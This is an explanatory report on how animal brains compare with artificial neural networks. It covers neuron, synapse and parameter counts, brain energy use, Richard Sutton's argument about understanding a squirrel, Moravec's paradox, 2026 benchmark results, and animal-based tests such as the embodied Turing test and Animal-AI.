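# Comparing brains with artificial networks: squirrel-level AI, simulated fly brains and the energy cost of intelligence

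## Brains and artificial networks in numbers

Artificial neural networks take their name, and some of their design, from animal nervous systems. People who disagree about the future of AI compare the two to argue about how near we are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Definitions of AGI differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores it on ten equally weighted abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and its GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%, though stronger models have appeared since.

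Three comparisons with animals come up often. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), holds that understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Biologists have mapped the wiring of the fruit fly and the nematode *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, and some people regard a computer simulation of that wiring as a step towards AGI. The third comparison is about energy, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts and AI data centres draw far more.

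### Neurons, units and parameters

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. In most animals it uses spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along a fibre called the axon. Spikes are all or nothing, so a stronger stimulus makes them more frequent, not bigger. The axon usually meets another neuron at a synapse, a junction where an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron either more or less likely to spike. But according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), biologists think that only a few of the nematode's neurons spike, and its motor neurons seem to rely mostly on voltages that rise and fall smoothly.

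An artificial unit is a piece of arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number, and applies a simple function *f* to the sum:

output = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of *f* replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output serves as an input to other units. The weights *w* and the added numbers *b* are the network's parameters, and what the network can do depends on their values.

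A program sets the parameter values during training. It feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, calculates how a slight change to each parameter would alter that error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps a very large number of times. Inference is the use of the trained network, with its parameters unchanged.

Computer scientists measure the computation in both training and inference in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. Language models handle text in fragments called tokens. As a rule of thumb, inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (one multiplication and one addition). Training takes about 6, because calculating the corrections to the parameters requires roughly twice as much arithmetic as producing the output. The companies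 with the strongest models mostly don't publish their parameter counts and training totals, so the example here is an older model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Meta reported that it has 405 billion parameters and was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives almost exactly that FLOP total.

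FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures the rate. Likewise, a joule is an amount of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second, so a 20-watt bulb uses 72,000 joules in an hour.

A brain's power use can be measured in watts, but its activity has no natural measure in FLOP/s, because neurons do not add and multiply decimal numbers. A FLOP/s figure for a brain describes a simulation of it, and depends on how detailed each model neuron is. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple model neurons would take around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A single modern AI chip can calculate that fast, but it has much less memory than the one to two terabytes they think the simulation would need.

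### How far a synapse resembles a parameter

Size comparisons usually compare the number of synapses in a brain with the number of parameters in a network. This is reasonable because a weight determines how strongly one unit's output affects the next unit, much as a synapse's strength does between neurons. Both brains and networks learn largely by changing these strengths. Connections also greatly outnumber the neurons or units they connect. A fruit fly's brain has several hundred synapses for each neuron, and a human brain probably has more than a thousand.

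The analogy between a weight and a synapse starts to fail because a synapse's strength depends on its recent activity. A weight multiplies every input by the same number, whereas a burst of spikes can leave a synapse stronger or weaker, sometimes for a moment and sometimes for much longer. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a range of ways to simulate synapses, from static weights, which treat a synapse exactly like a parameter, to rules that adjust each synapse according to its history of spikes. Their minimum standard for a brain emulation (a model that reproduces the causes of a brain's activity as well as its outputs) also requires that connections grow and disappear.

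Synapses keep changing throughout an animal's life, whereas a language model's parameters usually stay fixed once training ends. A squirrel that buries a nut and finds it again weeks later has kept some record of its location in its brain. When a user tells a chatbot their name, the model's parameters don't change, so the name stays available only while it remains in the text the model is processing, or if other software saves it and feeds it back in later. Hendrycks and colleagues identify long-term memory storage as a critical weakness of the models they scored, and fixed parameters are clearly part of the explanation. Developers can train a model further, but they do this separately from ordinary use.

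The comparison also depends on what counts as a connection, because one artificial unit feeds another through a single weight, while one neuron may contact another through many synapses. The difference is large in the fruit fly, whose brain has an essentially complete connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, reconstructed 139,255 neurons from electron-microscope images of one adult female and found 54.5 million synapses between them. For the same map, *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* gives 2,701,601 connections, counting each linked pair of neurons once per direction and leaving out links with too few synapses. A connection in this sense is arguably the closer counterpart of a weight. Counting these connections instead of synapses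 makes the fly's "parameter count" about twenty times smaller.

A language model with as many parameters as a brain has synapses would not necessarily have equivalent machinery. The model applies the same parameters to every token it processes, whereas a synapse sits in one place and connects one pair of cells.

### Six nervous systems and a language model

The best figures for mammals come from Herculano-Houzel's *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011). She multiplied published rates of glucose use per gram of brain in awake animals by brain mass, then compared the results with her own neuron counts. Her calorie totals imply a conversion of about 3 joules per micromole of glucose, which can be used to express her glucose figures in watts. For the fly, Zanichelli and colleagues cite a resting brain's oxygen use of about 160 picomoles a minute. This equals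 1.2 millionths of a watt at their conversion of 450 kilojoules per mole of oxygen.

| | Neurons | Synapses | Brain power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode (*C. elegans*) | 302 (whole body) | 5,000 to 10,000 | – |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 (brain) | 54.5 million between mapped neurons; about 130 million in all | 0.0000012 W |
| Honeybee | 600,000 to 960,000 | about 1 billion | – |
| Mouse | 71 million | about 1 trillion | 0.019 W |
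| Squirrel | 472 million | – | 0.17 W |
| Human | 86 billion | about 150 trillion | 23.5 W |
| Llama 3.1 405B | – | 405 billion parameters | – |

A dash means that the table gives no figure.

Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. The nematode's synapse count is given as a range because it depends on which connections are included. The first complete map, from 1986, had about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, plus some 2,000 junctions with muscle and 600 direct electrical contacts. Software counted the fly's synapses by detecting each one in the images. Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole mouse or human brain, so those totals are rough estimates. A common figure for the rat is about 450 billion, less than half the mouse's, although the rat has nearly three times as many neurons. At least one of those two figures must be badly wrong, so an argument that depends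 on a twofold or threefold difference in mammalian synapse counts has little support.

Neuron counts for mammals are much more reliable. The squirrel has nearly seven times as many neurons as the mouse and about one for every 180 in a human brain. Another count, for the grey squirrel, gives a similar figure of 454 million. *Updated Neuronal Scaling Rules for the Brains of Glires (Rodents/Lagomorphs)* reports that the squirrel's brain fits the same relationship between size and number of neurons as the brains of the rodents examined earlier.

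Even a good neuron count can mislead if it is read as a ranking of intelligence. An elephant has an estimated 257 billion neurons, three times the human total. The location of the neurons also matters. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) puts 69 billion of the human brain's neurons in the cerebellum, which is best known for helping to coordinate movement, and only 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the focus of most discussions of intelligence. Brain mass can mislead too, because neurons become larger on average as rodent brains gain more of them, but hardly do in primates. A large primate brain therefore has far more neurons than a rodent brain of the same weight would.

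In mammals, a brain's power use is nearly proportional to its number of neurons, so the power column contains less independent information than it seems to. Across the six species that Herculano-Houzel compared, from mouse to human, the number of neurons varied 1,213-fold, but glucose use per neuron varied only 1.4-fold and showed no trend with brain size. A neuron in these species uses about 0.3 billionths of a watt on average, although one in the cortex uses well over ten times as much as one in the cerebellum. The human brain uses a lot of energy because it has so many neurons. *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism* puts the brain's share of the body's energy at 8% in mice and 20 or 25% in humans. A fly neuron uses far less power than a mammalian one, roughly a thirtieth of the average by the figures above.

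If parameters were synapses, Llama's 405 billion would place it between the honeybee and the mouse, but this position is plainly no guide to what it can do. Unlike a mouse, it can write computer programs and passable essays, but it cannot find food in a field or escape from a cat. Its position in the table would be no more informative if it had ten times as many parameters. A machine's size may indicate that it has room for a certain amount of learned structure, but not how close it is to general intelligence.

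### Three senses of "milestone"

Much of the argument about squirrel-level AI and simulated fly brains therefore depends on what building one would achieve. The usual word for this is "milestone", which covers at least three different claims. Suppose a woman who wants to run a marathon has just completed her first 10 kilometres. Her run may be a prerequisite, since nobody can cover 42 kilometres without being able to cover 10. It may be a sign that the marathon is near, if people who run 10 kilometres at her pace usually manage the full distance within a year. Or it may be a lesson, if she discovers that she sets off too fast and corrects it in training.

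One run can be all of these, but something can easily be one without being the others. Learning to walk was also a prerequisite for her marathon, but her parents could learn nothing from it about when she would run one. A good result on a laboratory treadmill is a sign of fitness, though many marathon runners have never taken the test. She might learn more from an evening with an experienced runner than from either, but it wouldn't make her fitter or show that she is.

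Each claim needs different evidence. A single AI system that reached general intelligence without first matching a squirrel would refute the claim that squirrel-level AI is a prerequisite. Treating squirrel-level AI as a sign that AGI is close requires some reason to think the remaining distance is short, which is hard to give because there are no earlier cases of AGI from which to estimate that distance. Showing that a simulated fly brain is a lesson requires explaining what AI developers could learn from it and how they would use it. The simulation could teach them something even if AGI arrived by a route that owed nothing to flies, and even if completing it gave no indication of when AGI would arrive.

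## The argument that understanding a squirrel is most of the way to human intelligence

In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview that Dwarkesh Patel released in September 2025, Sutton said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence". He called language "just a small veneer on the surface". Patel had suggested that AI researchers should find out what makes humans special, since no other animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors, but Sutton thought the opposite was obvious.

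Sutton's claim is about understanding a squirrel, not building a machine that can do what a squirrel does. Developers could train a network to steer a robot squirrel through the trees without knowing how the network did it, much as they train language models whose workings they can't fully explain. And a biologist could know exactly how squirrels learn but lack the motors and batteries to build a convincing copy. Simulating an animal's brain is another possible route to understanding it, though researchers have started with much smaller brains than a squirrel's. Sutton was talking about explaining human intelligence, but the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's summary of his view in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), "If we understood a squirrel, we'd be almost done", could be misread as a claim about finishing a machine.

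He returned to the subject in 2026 in a second interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Javed is a former student of his, and the two had founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build AI systems that learn from their own experience. Sutton said that humans differ from other animals only in degree, and that squirrels can do very abstract things too, such as finding a way into any bird feeder. But he now put the fluent use of language at 20% or a quarter of intelligence, which is more than the word "veneer" suggests. Sequoia is a venture capital firm, and Sutton mentioned that he had talked to his hosts that day about investing, so he had a commercial reason to stress what language models lack.

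Sutton has not set his argument out in steps. To get from squirrels to a conclusion about AI, it needs something like these premises:

1. Human intelligence consists mostly of abilities that other animals share.
2. Those shared abilities are the hard part.
3. They come from one mechanism, which is learning from prediction and reward throughout life.
4. A system without that mechanism cannot become generally intelligent.

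The first three would make squirrels a good subject for anyone who wants to understand people. The fourth turns the argument into a criticism of language models.

### How much humans share with other animals

Sutton starts from the fact that humans were animals long before they could talk. Squirrels and people both have to see, keep their balance, find food and learn the consequences of their actions. In his view, the abilities that only people have are additions to a large set they share with other animals.

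Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, thinks what humans added matters more than what they share with other animals. In *Joseph Henrich*, an earlier interview with Patel, he argued that humans did not succeed through individual brainpower. Neanderthals had larger brains than the people who replaced them. Patel recalled from Henrich's work that stranded European explorers starved where foragers had lived for thousands of years. The explorers lacked knowledge that the foragers had inherited. Henrich attributes such knowledge to cultural evolution, in which people copy those who seem healthy or successful, sometimes make mistakes, and pass on the versions that work.

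One of Henrich's examples is bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. Rinsing it improves the taste and removes enough poison that nobody falls ill at once, but the remaining cyanide does harm over the years. People in South America developed a long series of steps that makes the root safe. When the plant reached Africa, people there ate it without the full treatment and developed goitre and other effects of the poison. A clever cook could not easily have worked out the missing steps, because the harmful amounts are too small to taste, according to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*. Someone who trusted their own judgement would probably have skipped the tedious parts and noticed nothing wrong. Henrich also described research on the bows of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. The men who make them understood some of the mechanics from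 use, but not the importance of how the wood compresses, and they could say little about what would happen with a different wood.

If Henrich is right, a scientist who fully understood squirrels would still not know why humans make semiconductors and squirrels don't. But his account also supports Sutton's argument a little, because if individual humans are not especially clever, a single human brain may well work much like other animals' brains. Sutton's argument depends largely on whether "human intelligence" means what one person could do alone or what people can do with everything they have inherited.

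Sutton accepted Henrich's account when Patel described it to him, but called this kind of learning "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning, prediction learning". Neither side has a way to measure how small it is. Someone who understood every part of a mobile phone except the radio would understand most of its parts, but not how it makes calls. Similarly, a squirrel may have most of the abilities that make up human intelligence, but it doesn't follow that understanding one would take us almost all the way to explaining what people achieve.

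### Whether the shared abilities are the hard part

The idea that an animal is harder to build than a mathematician is much older than language models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, supported it with a timeline of evolution:

| Arrival | Years ago |
|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.5 billion |
| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million |
| Insects | 450 million |
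| Reptiles | 370 million |
| Dinosaurs | 330 million |
| Mammals | 250 million |
| Primates | 120 million |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million |
| Writing | under 5,000 |
| Expert knowledge | the last few hundred |

Some of these dates differ from current estimates (palaeontologists put the first dinosaurs nearer 240 million years ago), but correcting them would not change the pattern. If the time since the first fish were compressed into one day, writing would appear within the last second. Brooks concluded that language, reason and expert knowledge are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By that essence he meant the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

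Most AI researchers at the time wrote programs that manipulated symbols. Brooks considered that they might object that evolution may have sped up because symbols had appeared, so researchers could start with symbols and skip the abilities of simpler animals. He replied that symbol-based robots performed worse than his own, which used layers of simple reactions. In the first layer, his robot Allen treated each sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, stronger when the obstacle was closer, and moved in the direction of the combined push. A second layer gave it a new random heading about every ten seconds, and a third sent it towards distant places, while the first still kept it from hitting things. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, ran three such layers on a single chip with 256 logic gates. These robots could get around a room without reasoning about it, which was a good argument against the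 symbolic robots of the day. But nobody had added reasoning to them, so they were no evidence that adding it would be easy.

Hans Moravec described the same imbalance in *The Universal Robot* (1991). Carnegie Mellon University, where he worked, had produced two computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but roboticists could offer only a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces. He estimated that the average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess and proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. The observation that tasks hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse, is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec explained it much as Brooks had. He argued that our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving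 for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so we are much better at seeing and moving than at reasoning. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". Sutton, who mentioned the paradox in both interviews, uses almost the same image.

The problem with this explanation is that the time natural selection took to produce an ability does not measure how hard an engineer would find it. No animal has evolved the ability to multiply ten-digit numbers instantly, but a pocket calculator does it with very simple circuits. Natural selection preserves changes that help animals reproduce, whether or not they increase intelligence. An ability can arrive late because it is difficult, because it would have been useless to earlier animals, or because it depends on several circumstances that rarely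 occur together.

Henrich argues that human abilities came late because brain tissue for learning from others uses a lot of energy and is useful only if the others know something worth learning, which they mostly don't until a culture has accumulated. He thinks our ancestors overcame this because they had hands, may have lived in large groups on the savanna, and went through a period when the climate changed at a suitable rate. If he is right, the abilities came late because these conditions were rare, so the delay doesn't show that the abilities were simple. Writing and expert knowledge, the last two entries in Brooks's timeline, came from people with much the same brains as their ancestors, who built on what those ancestors had learned. The speed of that cultural process doesn't show how hard it would be to build a machine that reasons.

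The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts both the paradox and its explanation. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he points out that nobody has tested it by taking a broad sample of tasks and comparing how hard they are for people and for computers. Researchers concentrate on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving those out makes the paradox appear to be true. He also notes that seeing was once a standard example of what computers could not do. That changed in about 2012, when neural networks became much better at recognising objects, largely because chips had become faster. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind these networks in the 1980s. These points don't show that a squirrel would be easy to build, but slow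 progress in the past is weak evidence that computers will take a long time to match the remaining animal abilities.

### Learning from prediction and reward

Sutton's argument depends on the shared abilities having a common source, since otherwise understanding a squirrel might mean learning a long list of unrelated tricks. He describes an animal's life as a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and intelligence as changing the actions to get more reward. Such a learner has a sense of its present situation and a policy for acting in it. It also has a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow, and a model of the world, which predicts what each action will lead to.

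The value function is his answer to the problem of distant rewards. A chess program that learned only from the final result would find it hard to tell which of its moves had been good. In temporal-difference learning, a method for which Sutton is well known, the program learns from the change between one prediction and the next:

error = reward + γ × (new prediction) − (old prediction)

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a win is worth 1, γ is 1, and the program predicts 0.5, an even chance. It then captures a bishop and raises its prediction to 0.7. The game isn't over, so the reward is still zero and the error is 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The program raises its estimate for the earlier position part of the way to 0.7 and becomes more likely to make the same capture in a similar position. Sutton thinks people who spend ten years building a company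 learn this way, because each sign of progress raises their expectation of success, which rewards what they have just done. Reward is only a small part of the information a learner gets, because it can also use everything it sees or feels to correct its model of the world.

Sutton gives imitation little role in learning. He says that nobody shows an animal which muscles to contract, and that "Squirrels don't go to school". Even a pupil who is told that the capital of France is Paris has to discover how to say "Paris" with his own mouth.

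Karpathy agrees that animals do not learn from examples of correct muscle movements, but he doubts that they learn most of what they can do. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It would not get far if it twitched its muscles at random, as a reinforcement learner with no prior knowledge would. Karpathy infers that evolution has set up the zebra's brain through its DNA. He thinks much of what people call learning in animals is maturation, and the rest is fine adjustment of a system that was powerful from the start. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Karpathy went further in a later interview, saying that animals use reinforcement learning only for tasks that don't involve intelligence.

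The zebra is only an illustration, and a squirrel would suit Sutton better. Newborn squirrels are blind and hairless and spend weeks in the nest, which leaves more time for learning, though their brains are also maturing. Sutton doesn't deny that animals are born with knowledge, and in 2026 he said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". But the more of a squirrel's ability comes from its genes, the less a theory of how it learns can explain about squirrels, let alone people.

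*An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes human learning as rarely purely social or purely individual, and trial and error as most effective within arrangements such as apprenticeship. Sutton and Javed can accommodate this by counting teachers and books as part of the learner's experience, and Javed said that AI systems should learn from human culture in that way. The learner may then need only one mechanism, but that mechanism would not explain why an apprentice can learn so much more from a master than a squirrel can learn from another squirrel.

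### Whether a general system has to learn this way

Developers build a language model in nearly the opposite order. They first train it to predict the next token in a vast amount of human writing, which is called pretraining. They then apply reinforcement learning, often on tasks with answers that a program can check, and release the model with its parameters fixed. Sutton objects that pretraining teaches a model what a person would say rather than what will happen, and gives it no goal for judging which replies are better. He objects even more to the fixed parameters. He and Javed propose the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much larger than any mind that nobody could teach a system everything in advance. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning how a particular company works and what its clients like.

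In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel agrees with Sutton about the gap. He considers the ability to learn continuously from the environment "obviously necessary for true AGI" and says that current training methods do not provide it. Part of the reason is that a reward contains so little information. A model may produce tens of thousands of tokens in one attempt at a task and receive only a signal of whether it succeeded, whereas an animal learns from everything it observes along the way.

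Patel disagrees that imitation is the wrong place to start. He sees next-token prediction as reinforcement learning with very short episodes, in which the model guesses one token and receives a reward according to how well it predicted the true one. This training also makes later learning possible. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but a model that began by producing random symbols would almost never write a correct proof, so it would have no success to learn from. Patel compares human text to fossil fuels, which are finite but allowed civilisation to reach the stage where it could build solar panels.

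Both men cite DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo started by learning from human games and beat every human player. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned entirely by playing against itself and was stronger. Sutton sees this as another case of learning from experience overtaking human knowledge, and warns that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to become attached to it. Patel points out that AlphaGo was already superhuman, even though it started from human games. He expects that the kind of system Sutton proposes will probably win in the end, even if language models reach AGI first and then help to build it. Their disagreement over the fourth premise is therefore narrower than it seemed in the interview, and is about which kind of system will come first.

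Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because it gives a network the starting knowledge that a zebra gets from its genes. He thinks the result is less like an animal than like a ghost, an imperfect replica of humanity distilled from its documents. Further training might make these ghosts more like animals, or they might stay as different from animals as planes are from birds and still change the world. In either case, developers could borrow curiosity and play from animals. Sutton describes animal learning as an inspiration for AI and not a constraint on it, so he demands that a machine keep learning but not that it behave like a squirrel.

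Leaving a model's training switched on would not be enough to satisfy Sutton. Javed explained that updating a whole model on a single new example damages what it already knew, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The company behind Cursor, a programming tool, avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its model on all of it together, but the model then learns what those users have in common rather than what any one of them wants to teach it. Sutton proposes letting each parameter learn how far it should move, so that most barely change, and continually adding new units with random weights so that the network does not run out of variety. Javed thinks this would require training a new model from the beginning. Patel suggests instead letting an existing model decide when to train on what it has seen, though he says he has no idea how well this would work.

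A model may also be able to manage without changing its parameters. Karpathy points out that developers already let models keep notes in files and later read them back into their context, the text they are currently processing. Sutton does not regard this as learning, because the model formed its concepts while its parameters were changing and no longer forms new ones. The premise is partly true by definition, since Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI in a way that excludes any system that cannot retain what it learns, however much else it can do. Whether such a system could still do most intellectual work is an empirical question, and the results of 2026 are relevant to it.

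### What the results of 2026 change

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, an article from the technology outlet QbitAI, reports both this score and the best result when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, about 5% on an earlier version of the problems. Nobody built an AI with a squirrel's abilities between those dates, so animal competence is not a prerequisite for solving advanced mathematical problems, at least for a machine that can learn from human writing. The people who produced that writing had animal bodies and learned throughout their lives, so Astra may have benefited indirectly from those abilities.

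The result is evidence against Brooks and Moravec's view that reasoning depends on the ability to perceive and act, because Astra can do mathematics without a body. But it supports their view that reasoning is easier than perceiving and acting. If they were right about that, we would expect a machine to master research problems before anyone built a competent robot squirrel, as has happened.

Sutton would probably not be persuaded, since he had answered the point a year earlier. When Patel raised the Olympiad medals, Sutton said that mathematics is closer to "standard planning", whereas "The empirical world has to be learned." He repeated this in 2026. In mathematics "we know what the operators are", he said, and a proof-checking program can confirm whether each step is valid. A squirrel has to find out which branches will bear its weight. Sutton's reply is fair, and he made it before Astra's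 score, so he didn't invent it to explain the score away. Still, someone who knows which steps are permitted may not know which ones to take, and for most people choosing the steps is what makes mathematics hard.

Another result from the same month fits less well with Sutton's view. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. People can solve every game. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). It scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Six months earlier, the best model had scored 0.5%. In the 2025 interview, Sutton had said that language models make no changes in response to what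 happens. In 2026 he claimed that no AI system had learned a model of its world and then planned with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. Astra seems to do something close to that in these games.

The games are small, though, and their designers made sure that a person could work out each one. The difference between the two harnesses suggests that a lot depends on how the software preserves what the model has learned. A squirrel can use this autumn's discoveries next autumn without anyone managing its context. Neither benchmark tests this ability, so Sutton's point about learning throughout life still stands. If a language model spent a year in one job and came to know the work as well as a good employee, Sutton would have been right about what was missing, but Patel would have been right that developers could add it to what they already had.

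The 2026 scores also don't measure physical skill, because neither benchmark requires a body. In January of that year, Narayanan still listed football among the tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. He also thought self-driving cars were already much safer than human drivers, so machines can acquire at least some physical skills to a high standard. But a car does one job on roads that people built for it, after years of work by engineers. A squirrel can climb an unfamiliar tree, judge a jump it has never made, and get into a bird feeder that its owner has tried to protect from squirrels.

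## Testing machines on what animals can do

Sutton doesn't say how to tell whether a machine has reached a squirrel's level, and there seems to be no agreed test. To design one, researchers would have to list what squirrels can do, measure how well they do it, and find a fair way to give a machine the same tasks. Biologists have done some of the measuring, and AI researchers have turned experiments on other animals into tests for machines.

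### What squirrels can do

A squirrel leaping from a branch has to choose where to take off. The gap narrows as it moves away from the trunk, but the branch also bends more and absorbs some of its push. Hunt, Jinn and colleagues (2021) studied this choice in wild fox squirrels in *Acrobatic squirrels learn to leap and land on tree branches without falling*. They built three artificial branches that bent by different amounts but were equally thick, so the squirrels could not judge the bending by eye. On the stiffest branch, some squirrels went so far out that they could cross without leaping. On the bendier ones, they took off nearer the base and leapt gaps of more than three body lengths.

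The researchers described the choice as a trade-off between two costs:

total cost = a × (cost of the gap) + b × (cost of the bending)

The researchers assumed that a squirrel takes off where the weighted total of distance and bending is lowest. When the weights *a* and *b* were equal, the predicted take-off point was wrong by 1.16 body lengths on average. Fitting the weights to the squirrels' behaviour reduced the error to 0.31 body lengths, with bending counting 6.2 times as much as distance. Fitting was bound to reduce the error, but the same pair of weights worked for all three branches, which suggests that the squirrels were making a trade-off of this kind.

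In a second experiment, five squirrels leapt from a thin steel beam that bent nearly three times as much as anything they had leapt from before. At first they missed the ideal landing height by up to half a body length. They improved within five attempts, mainly by changing their speed at take-off. None fell, because a squirrel that came in too low or too high could grab the perch and swing round it.

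The third experiment varied the distance and height of the perch. To the researchers' surprise, the squirrels pushed off a vertical surface beside the gap in mid-leap. They never did so when the gap was half a metre, but at one metre they did so on every leap to a level or lower perch and on 74% of leaps to a higher one. They generally used the surface to slow down before landing, and those moving fastest slowed down most.

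Five attempts is very few for machine learning, but these squirrels already knew how to leap. Hunt and colleagues describe the squirrels' learning as recalibrating an existing skill. A fair comparison would therefore be with a robot that could already leap and was then tested on an unfamiliar branch. Comparing the squirrels with a network that started from random parameters would leave out evolution and the squirrels' earlier practice.

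Remembering where food is buried is harder to test, because a squirrel that digs up a nut may have smelled it. Lucia Jacobs, who also worked on the leaping study, controlled for smell in a 1991 experiment with Emily Liman. They let grey squirrels bury hazelnuts in an arena and brought the squirrels back days later. The squirrels dug up more nuts from their own sites than from nearby sites that other squirrels had chosen. Smell would have helped equally with both, so the squirrels must have remembered at least some of the locations.

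### The embodied Turing test

*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) proposed a general form for tests of this kind, an embodied version of the Turing test. Its 27 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and *Nature Communications* published it in 2023. In Alan Turing's original test of 1950, a judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a machine. In the embodied version, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living animal.

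Each species would have its own test. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might face a test "on its ability to jump through trees". The proposal gives no further detail about squirrels, such as how wide the gaps should be, how many falls to allow, or whether the machine would also have to find nuts. It suggests that funders and large research organisations could standardise the tests, and that researchers could compare machines with an ethogram, a catalogue of everything a species does.

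A robot that landed perfectly every time would also fail a test that requires it to be indistinguishable from a squirrel, since real squirrels often land too low and swing up. This requirement is sensible for explaining squirrels, because a machine that makes the same mistakes as a squirrel is more likely to work in the same way, but it is a poor way to measure how capable the machine is.

Zador and colleagues use Moravec's argument that abstract thought evolved recently to connect their test to general AI. They infer that the step from animal to human intelligence would be considerably smaller than the work of matching animals. They add that animals quickly evolve new skills when their environment changes, which suggests a common core that engineers could adapt from one species to another, "and even to humans". This argument is reasonable for squirrels and beavers, which are both rodents,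 but much weaker for humans, because no rodent has adapted to its environment by developing language.

In 2022, Zador and his colleagues proposed reaching the harder tests in stages, from worms and flies (which researchers can already simulate in part) to fish, rodents and primates. They thought no AI system was close to passing. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Zador, an authority on brains, still held that animals "from ants to octopuses" move and handle objects far better than robots do, though this was his judgement rather than a test result.

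### How Animal-AI turns an experiment into a test

Animal-AI tests individual abilities, not whether a machine could pass for an animal. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated, fenced arena with realistic physics. The agent is a ball with a camera. It can roll forwards and backwards and turn, and it gains points by touching green and yellow spheres that serve as food. The arena may also contain walls, ramps, tunnels, boxes to push and areas of floor where the agent loses points or the test ends. Researchers can use these pieces to recreate many of the experiments that psychologists carry out on animals.

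One such experiment tests object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) describes a version in which the agent faces a wall and a piece of food appears to one side, then moves behind it. A barrier divides the space behind the wall, with the food on one side and a hole on the other. An agent that forgets the food has no reason to choose the correct side. The designers make the test harder by moving the food faster.

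An agent could pass this test without object permanence, for example by always heading for the last place it saw something green. Psychologists have the same difficulty with animals, so they vary the set-up. Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020), in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, mention an experiment with chicks a few days old in which one of two screens is too small to hide the object. A chick that searches behind the larger screen has taken account of where the object could fit. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes a more direct check, in which researchers wrote 30 artificial agents to test a method of measuring object permanence. The agents included "fraudsters" that behaved as if they had the ability without having it.

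A tester also has to check whether an agent succeeds only because the test resembles its training. Beyret and colleagues trained one agent on small mazes with a two-by-two layout and another on arenas with randomly placed walls, then tested both on four kinds of maze. The first agent solved 99% of the two-by-two mazes, 78% of the three-by-three mazes and 41% of the circular ones. The second solved 64%, 70% and 39%. The maze-trained agent's lead was therefore 35 percentage points on two-by-two mazes but only 2 on circular ones. For this reason, the researchers kept the tests secret in their 2019 competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. Sixty teams had four months to train an agent in arenas of their own design before it faced 300 tasks, each in three versions.

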